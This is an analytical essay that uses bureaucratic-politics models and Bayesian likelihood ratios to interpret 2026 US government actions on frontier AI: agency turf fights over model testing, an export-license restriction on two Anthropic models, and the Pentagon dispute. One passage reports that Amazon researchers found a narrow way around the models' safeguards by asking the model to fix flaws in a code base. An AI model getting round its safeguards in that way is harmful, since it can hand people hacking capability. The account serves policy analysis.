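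People who infer a strategic belief from a state's conduct normally use the unitary actor model. Under the other two models, the same conduct could also result from organizational routine or turf. An organizational routine is a standing procedure that an organization follows whatever its leaders believe. Turf is an agency's interest in keeping or enlarging its authority, budget and staff.

Allison's best-known example of routine is the Soviet missile sites that American spy planes photographed in Cuba in October 1962. The Soviet Union had shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews did so little to hide the sites that analysts could recognize them from the air. Allison's explanation was that the crews built the sites as they always had. Their procedures came from the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide a site from the air, and nobody had written new ones for Cuba. An observer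 who assumed that a single planner was responsible would naturally have concluded that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles, perhaps to test their nerve.

Later testimony supports most of this. General Yesin, who took part in the deployment, recalled in an account summarized by the Belfer Center that the units did have camouflage nets, but the nets were designed for Russian conifer forests, not palm groves. Because of extreme secrecy in Moscow, only a small circle of General Staff officers had planned the operation, and none of them was a missile specialist. This partly explains why the deployment was poorly concealed in Cuba.

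Suppose an analyst in 1962 thought there was a 10% chance that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to discover the missiles. If he wanted this, the crews would leave the sites exposed with probability 0.9. If he didn't, a single careful planner would leave them exposed with probability 0.05, but crews following their usual procedures might do so with probability 0.7. After seeing the exposed sites, an analyst who assumed a single planner would use a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise the 10% to 67%. An analyst who knew about the procedures would use a ratio of 1.3 and raise it to only 12.5%.

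Robert Jervis found that observers often see other states' behavior as more centralized, planned and coordinated than it is. In the late 1880s, for example, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, so each grew more suspicious. Jervis also found that actors overestimate their role in other people's policies. A company hurt by two government decisions may therefore see a campaign against it when two offices have acted separately.

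### When a president overrides the agencies

Allison's critics thought he had made leaders look too weak. Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that agencies can set policy on their own only where the president isn't paying attention, and that presidents pay attention to what they value. The president also appoints the heads of the agencies, decides whose advice to hear and influences their budgets. During the missile crisis, Kennedy rejected his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base after it shot down an American plane.

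Krasner also doubted that officials' jobs determine their opinions. In the debates about Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense favored diplomacy and the secretary of state defended the military's position. Routines explain small changes much better than sudden ones, such as Nixon's visit to China, which nobody could have predicted from the State Department's standard procedures.

If Krasner is right, a president has to spend time and goodwill to overrule his agencies, so an observer can learn from seeing him do it. Suppose a president who holds the superweapon view would take a certain decision away from the responsible agency with probability 0.3, and one who doesn't hold it would do so with probability 0.05. The ratio is 6, so an override would raise the observer's estimate that the president holds the view from 30% to 72%. But an override shows only that he cares about something,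 which may be the danger of AI or the companies that would have to comply.

It can also be hard to tell whether an override has occurred. Andrew Rudalevige's book *By Executive Order*, as described in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, portrays organizations as constraining the president even when he issues orders. Agencies help write many of the documents he signs, so his signature may mean that he imposed his own view or that one agency prevailed over another.

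### The contest over who tests AI models

In 2026 several American agencies competed to evaluate frontier models. The incumbent was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration had created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. The table lists what an observer might have expected at each step if the White House held the superweapon view, and what they might have expected if agencies were mainly defending their turf.

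| Step | The superweapon view predicts | Turf predicts |
|---|---|---|
| May 5: Commerce announces testing agreements, then removes the announcement | Tests of every frontier model, with little publicity | Commerce advertises its role and rivals object |
| May 21: Trump cancels an executive order on testing | A stricter order, or none if he fears slowing American labs | Whoever would lose authority lobbies against the order |
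| Late May: a proposal to move testing to the intelligence agencies | Testing goes wherever secrets are safest | Each agency argues that it should do the testing |
| June 2: Trump signs a different order | Compulsory tests for every ability that could bring decisive power | The winners divide the work and the loser gets a minor role |
| June: CAISI stops publishing its evaluations | Secrecy about dangerous abilities, whoever tests for them | Silence from the agency that lost |
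| By November: CAISI gets a new name and informally reports to the White House | Much more money and staff | New titles and reporting lines |

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that on May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, which CAISI had renegotiated. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering tighter oversight of new models. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces the opening of the announcement, which describes CAISI's role as assigned under the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An agency that thinks the White House is about to assign a job has good reason to publicize that it already does that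 work.

Within days the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, a person familiar with the matter said this happened while the White House was working out its own order on AI. A turf dispute explains the removal better than secrecy does, since the news was already public and the page described a role for CAISI that other officials wanted to reassign. But a press office might also remove a page because it had gone up before the White House was ready.

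On May 21 Trump called off the signing of an order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate, saying he worried that it could weaken America's advantage in AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says he cancelled it hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. This was the kind of override Krasner described, but it is hard to interpret. A president who thinks AI is an ordinary industry would not want to burden it with paperwork, but one who expects a superweapon might also cancel the order to avoid slowing down the Americans who are building it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, even though Trump's personal involvement shows that he cared about the result.

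The Next Web describes three factions in what participants called a "knife fight". Commerce wanted civilians to keep running the tests of AI models, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to run them, and aides close to the industry wanted as little regulation as possible. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Its supporters argued that intelligence agencies needed to examine any model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the tests as part of a weapons program.

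Each side reached the conclusion that would enlarge or protect its own authority, as one would expect from agencies competing over turf. Commerce's argument was also weaker than it sounded, because the companies had evidently already accepted a good deal of secrecy. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the May agreements already provided for tests in classified environments.

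But the officials may have believed what they argued. In a 1958 study, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave business executives from different departments the same information and asked what would be best for the whole company. Their answers strongly reflected their own departments. Similarly, an intelligence officer who works on foreign hackers may sincerely see Mythos as a weapon, and a NIST scientist may sincerely see it as something to measure. Turf and belief are then hard to separate because the job helped produce the belief.

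### What the June order gave to whom

Trump signed a different order on June 2. Under the order (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Companies could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order did not mention CAISI, and Commerce kept only a consulting role, which it had to exercise through the director of NIST. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the first draft had not included the requirement to go through NIST's director, and that the access period in an earlier outline was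 90 days.

The distribution of work fits the turf explanation very well. The NSA gained decision-making power, the Treasury gained a role in technology policy, and Commerce lost influence. The classified tests also fit the superweapon view, but the rest of the order fits it badly. The tests cover only hacking, but a government that expected a decisive weapon would surely also want to know whether a model could speed up research on its successors. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a compulsory license. If a White House that held the superweapon view would accept such terms with probability 0.2, and one that did not would accept them with probability 0.6, an observer who initially put the probability that the White House held the view at 30% would lower it to 12.5%.

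By then CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. He cited a June 9 Wall Street Journal report about the instructions. A government that feared a superweapon would want to hide what American models can do. But CAISI had also been publishing evaluations of Chinese models, most recently of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, and Budd pointed out that these helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Protecting American secrets is a weaker reason to withhold these evaluations, although they can still reveal how American officials test models.

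The NSA kept expanding its role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency in August as taking a key part in the voluntary testing program. Its wish for access to every model is weak evidence of what it believes about AI, since it would ask for this whether it expected a superweapon or wanted a larger mission.

By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. The new name therefore shows that the center was willing to adopt the president's wording, not that the government expects superintelligence.

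Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. If the president's advisers had become worried about AI, they might well want to hear directly from the people who test it. They might also want to control what those people say, as some critics fear. Others hope that the White House's interest will bring the center more money.

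So far the center's budget is better evidence of the White House's view than its name is. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, and no permanent director. In April the administration hired a director and removed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The probability that the White House would leave the center in this condition might be 0.3 if it held the superweapon view, since it could be paying for the real work through the NSA's secret budget, and 0.7 if it did not. The estimated probability that it holds the view would then fall from 30% to about 15%. This evidence overlaps with the evidence from the June order, since the same decision to favor the NSA may explain both.

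### An export rule applied to a chatbot

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out using its testing program as a licensing system, his administration required a license for two AI models. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement by letter, using a different law.

The alarm came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about 24 hours, on June 12, Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei. The letter is quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic now needed a license to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to "any destination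 worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

Existing export rules account for much of this. The Commerce Department can send a particular company an "is informed" letter, which tells it, confidentially and without warning, that it needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The rules also treat some conversations with foreign persons inside the United States as exports, known as deemed exports. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law may treat this as an export to India. For these purposes, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organization incorporated abroad.

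These export rules suit blueprints and machine tools better than chatbots. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that users might copy a model through distillation, but its own guidance says that potential access to technology is not a release. The provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but his letter applied to all foreigners.

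The Biden administration had written a rule that would have put model weights on the control list and given Commerce a somewhat better tool. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, so when officials wanted to stop a model a year later, they used the tools that remained.

Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Ferren explains in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that the company could not screen its users by nationality. Even if screening caught 99% of a model's foreign users, it would miss 200,000 out of 20 million, and each could count as a violation. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably kept the models running.

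Nobody in Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, though from abroad the shutdown could easily have looked like a decision by Washington to withdraw a dangerous technology from the whole world. Like the exposed missiles in Cuba, the most striking feature of the episode resulted from applying standard rules to an unusual situation. Ferren reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, nevertheless warned other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Carney may have been right about the danger, since customers can lose access just as easily when nobody intends it.

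The same rules explain why the letter singled out foreigners. An American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one, and a French bank needs its defenses as much as an American bank does, so a government designing a response to hacking would probably distinguish users by what they do. Because export law distinguishes people by nationality, the restriction on foreigners is only weak evidence that officials were thinking about a race between nations.

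Routine does not explain why Lutnick sent a letter at all. No standing procedure required one, and the department had never used these powers against an AI model in this way. Somebody decided the problem justified upsetting one of the country's most valuable companies over a weekend, which is reasonable evidence of alarm about hacking. Turf may also have contributed, because Commerce had just lost most of its role in AI testing and controlled the one legal tool that could stop a model immediately. But the Treasury, which received Amazon's warning, would have had to ask Commerce for an export restriction even if no one at Commerce cared about turf.

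### The reversal

Commerce began to ease its restrictions after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it had stronger safeguards. This decision makes sense if officials worried about hackers, because they could vet the organizations on a list but not the general public. The list also gave Commerce a say over who could use the most capable model in the country, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

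On June 30 he lifted the restrictions on both models. Suppose an administration with the superweapon view would have imposed them with probability 0.3, and one without it with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio of 3 would raise an observer's estimate that the administration holds the view from 30% to 56%. Suppose also that, after imposing them, an administration with the view would lift them within 18 days with probability 0.3, and one without it with probability 0.9. That ratio is one third, which returns the estimate to 30%, so on these figures the two decisions together provide no evidence about the administration's strategic belief.

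The safeguards might have improved enough in 18 days to satisfy even a worried government. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols for releases. But Axios found it unclear how the company had addressed the original concern. If officials could show that Anthropic had fixed a serious gap in its safeguards, the reversal would be much weaker evidence against the superweapon view.

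### What Anthropic's resistance shows

Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly objected to it. A cynic, Stratechery writes, might ask why a company that warns about its own models would fight a government for "doing exactly what you claim to want". By this argument, Anthropic should have welcomed the shutdown if it sincerely feared AI.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow way around the safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. It added that nobody had found a universal method for unlocking the model's hacking abilities in weeks of testing before the launch.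 Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

None of this conflicts with the superweapon view, since someone can expect a future model to give its owner decisive power and still think Fable 5 is safe enough to sell. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to object. It had just filed confidentially for a share sale, investors valued it at more than $900 billion, and hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model. If a lab with the superweapon view would object with probability 0.85 and a lab without it with probability 0.95, the objection lowers a 30% estimate that Anthropic holds the view only to 28%.

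Anthropic's position on the government's powers is slightly more informative. The company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as they act under a statute with a fair process and technical evidence. A lab that supported such powers only to burden its competitors might have dropped the idea the day the government used a similar power against it. But Anthropic gave up nothing by repeating its policy, and abandoning it that day would have looked opportunistic.

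Stratechery's explanation is that Anthropic believes it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough, and so thinks it should have the final say over how people use its models. If so, Anthropic would resist even a well-founded order, whereas its own account implies that it would accept one. Its response to the June order doesn't show which account is right, because Lutnick gave no detailed reasons and the legal basis was doubtful. Its response to an order that followed a proper process and rested on published tests would. Anthropic obeyed the June order quickly, but this is not clear evidence either, since it faced criminal penalties. A customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit on June 23.

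### A supply chain risk that the NSA uses

The Pentagon had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. The company wanted limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department.

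Chatham House adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries. The NSA is part of the department that applied the label. The unitary actor model therefore implies that the Pentagon considers Anthropic too dangerous to buy from but trusts it to help with these operations.

The two decisions don't contradict each other if different people made them for different reasons. Hegseth and his aides were disputing whether a supplier could set conditions on the military, and a severe punishment would discourage other suppliers from trying. The NSA's operators wanted the best tool for their job. A June 5 directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, which suggests that the dispute was more about control than about any defect in Claude.

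The label is weak evidence about the superweapon view, because a department that expected a decisive weapon would have strong reasons both to punish a company that limited its use and to avoid losing access to it. The NSA's use of Mythos is good evidence that its operators find the model useful for hacking. But an agency that saw AI as a general-purpose technology would also use the best hacking software it could get.

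Some people saw the June export order as a continuation of the Pentagon's campaign. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, and recalls that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". But the warning reached Lutnick through Amazon and the Treasury, and later in June OpenAI reportedly limited its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. Suppose an observer initially put the probability that the order was mainly retaliation at 40%, and thought officials would also have restrained OpenAI with probability 20% if they were mainly retaliating and 50% if they were alarmed about hacking. The restraint on OpenAI would then lower the observer's estimate to 21%. Jervis's finding about coordination also counts against retaliation, because two departments can hurt one company without a common plan.

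### Conduct that turf and routine explain badly

Since turf and routine can explain so much, observers need to look for acts that an agency would not perform for its own benefit or out of habit. One such act is giving up something valuable for another agency's project. In 1942 the US Army needed metal for the magnets that would separate uranium for an atomic bomb, and copper was scarce. The Treasury lent it more than 13,000 tons of silver. No routine covered such a request, and the Treasury gained no authority by granting it. The loan was strong evidence that people powerful enough to obtain it believed in the bomb, though not that Treasury officials did, since they did not know what the silver was for. Because the Treasury expected the silver back, the loan was weaker evidence than a permanent transfer would have been.

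The June 2 order also involved several departments, but most of them gained something from it. A closer equivalent to the silver would be the Energy Department giving up its best supercomputers to an AI project that another department controlled. Suppose a government that held the superweapon view would arrange this with probability 0.2, and any other government with probability 0.02. An observer who learned of the arrangement would raise their probability that the government held the superweapon view from 30% to 81%.

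Officials' actions are also better evidence of their beliefs when they give up their own authority. Turf would explain why the NSA asked to see every model or Commerce defended civilian testing, but not why the NSA recommended letting CAISI publish or Commerce asked Congress to move its export powers to a new AI agency. When Lutnick lifted the June restrictions, he gave up a license requirement that had let him choose Anthropic's customers, so turf explains the end of the episode less well than its beginning. His decision is some evidence that officials did not regard foreign access to these models as a grave danger, although complaints from allies and companies could also have persuaded him. He also gave up less than it seems, since Commerce could send another letter.

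Policies that survive a change of officials can be informative for a similar reason, since a single official's ambition or grudge usually stops affecting policy when that official leaves. Axios quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as warning that the Trump administration's readiness to change course whenever the president's views do makes its AI policy hard to predict. A restriction that lasted under several commerce secretaries and presidents of both parties would be better evidence of a settled expectation than one that lasted 18 days.

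Government offices often survive because nobody closes them, so a policy that outlasts a change of administration says more about officials' beliefs if they had to make an effort to keep it. Trump's officials dropped Biden's rule on model weights, but they renegotiated the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed new ones with three more companies. That took some work from an administration that had promised to remove burdens on AI. The agreements are decent evidence that officials in both parties think someone in government should examine frontier models, but much weaker evidence that they expect a superweapon, since governments also set safety standards for ordinary products such as electrical equipment.
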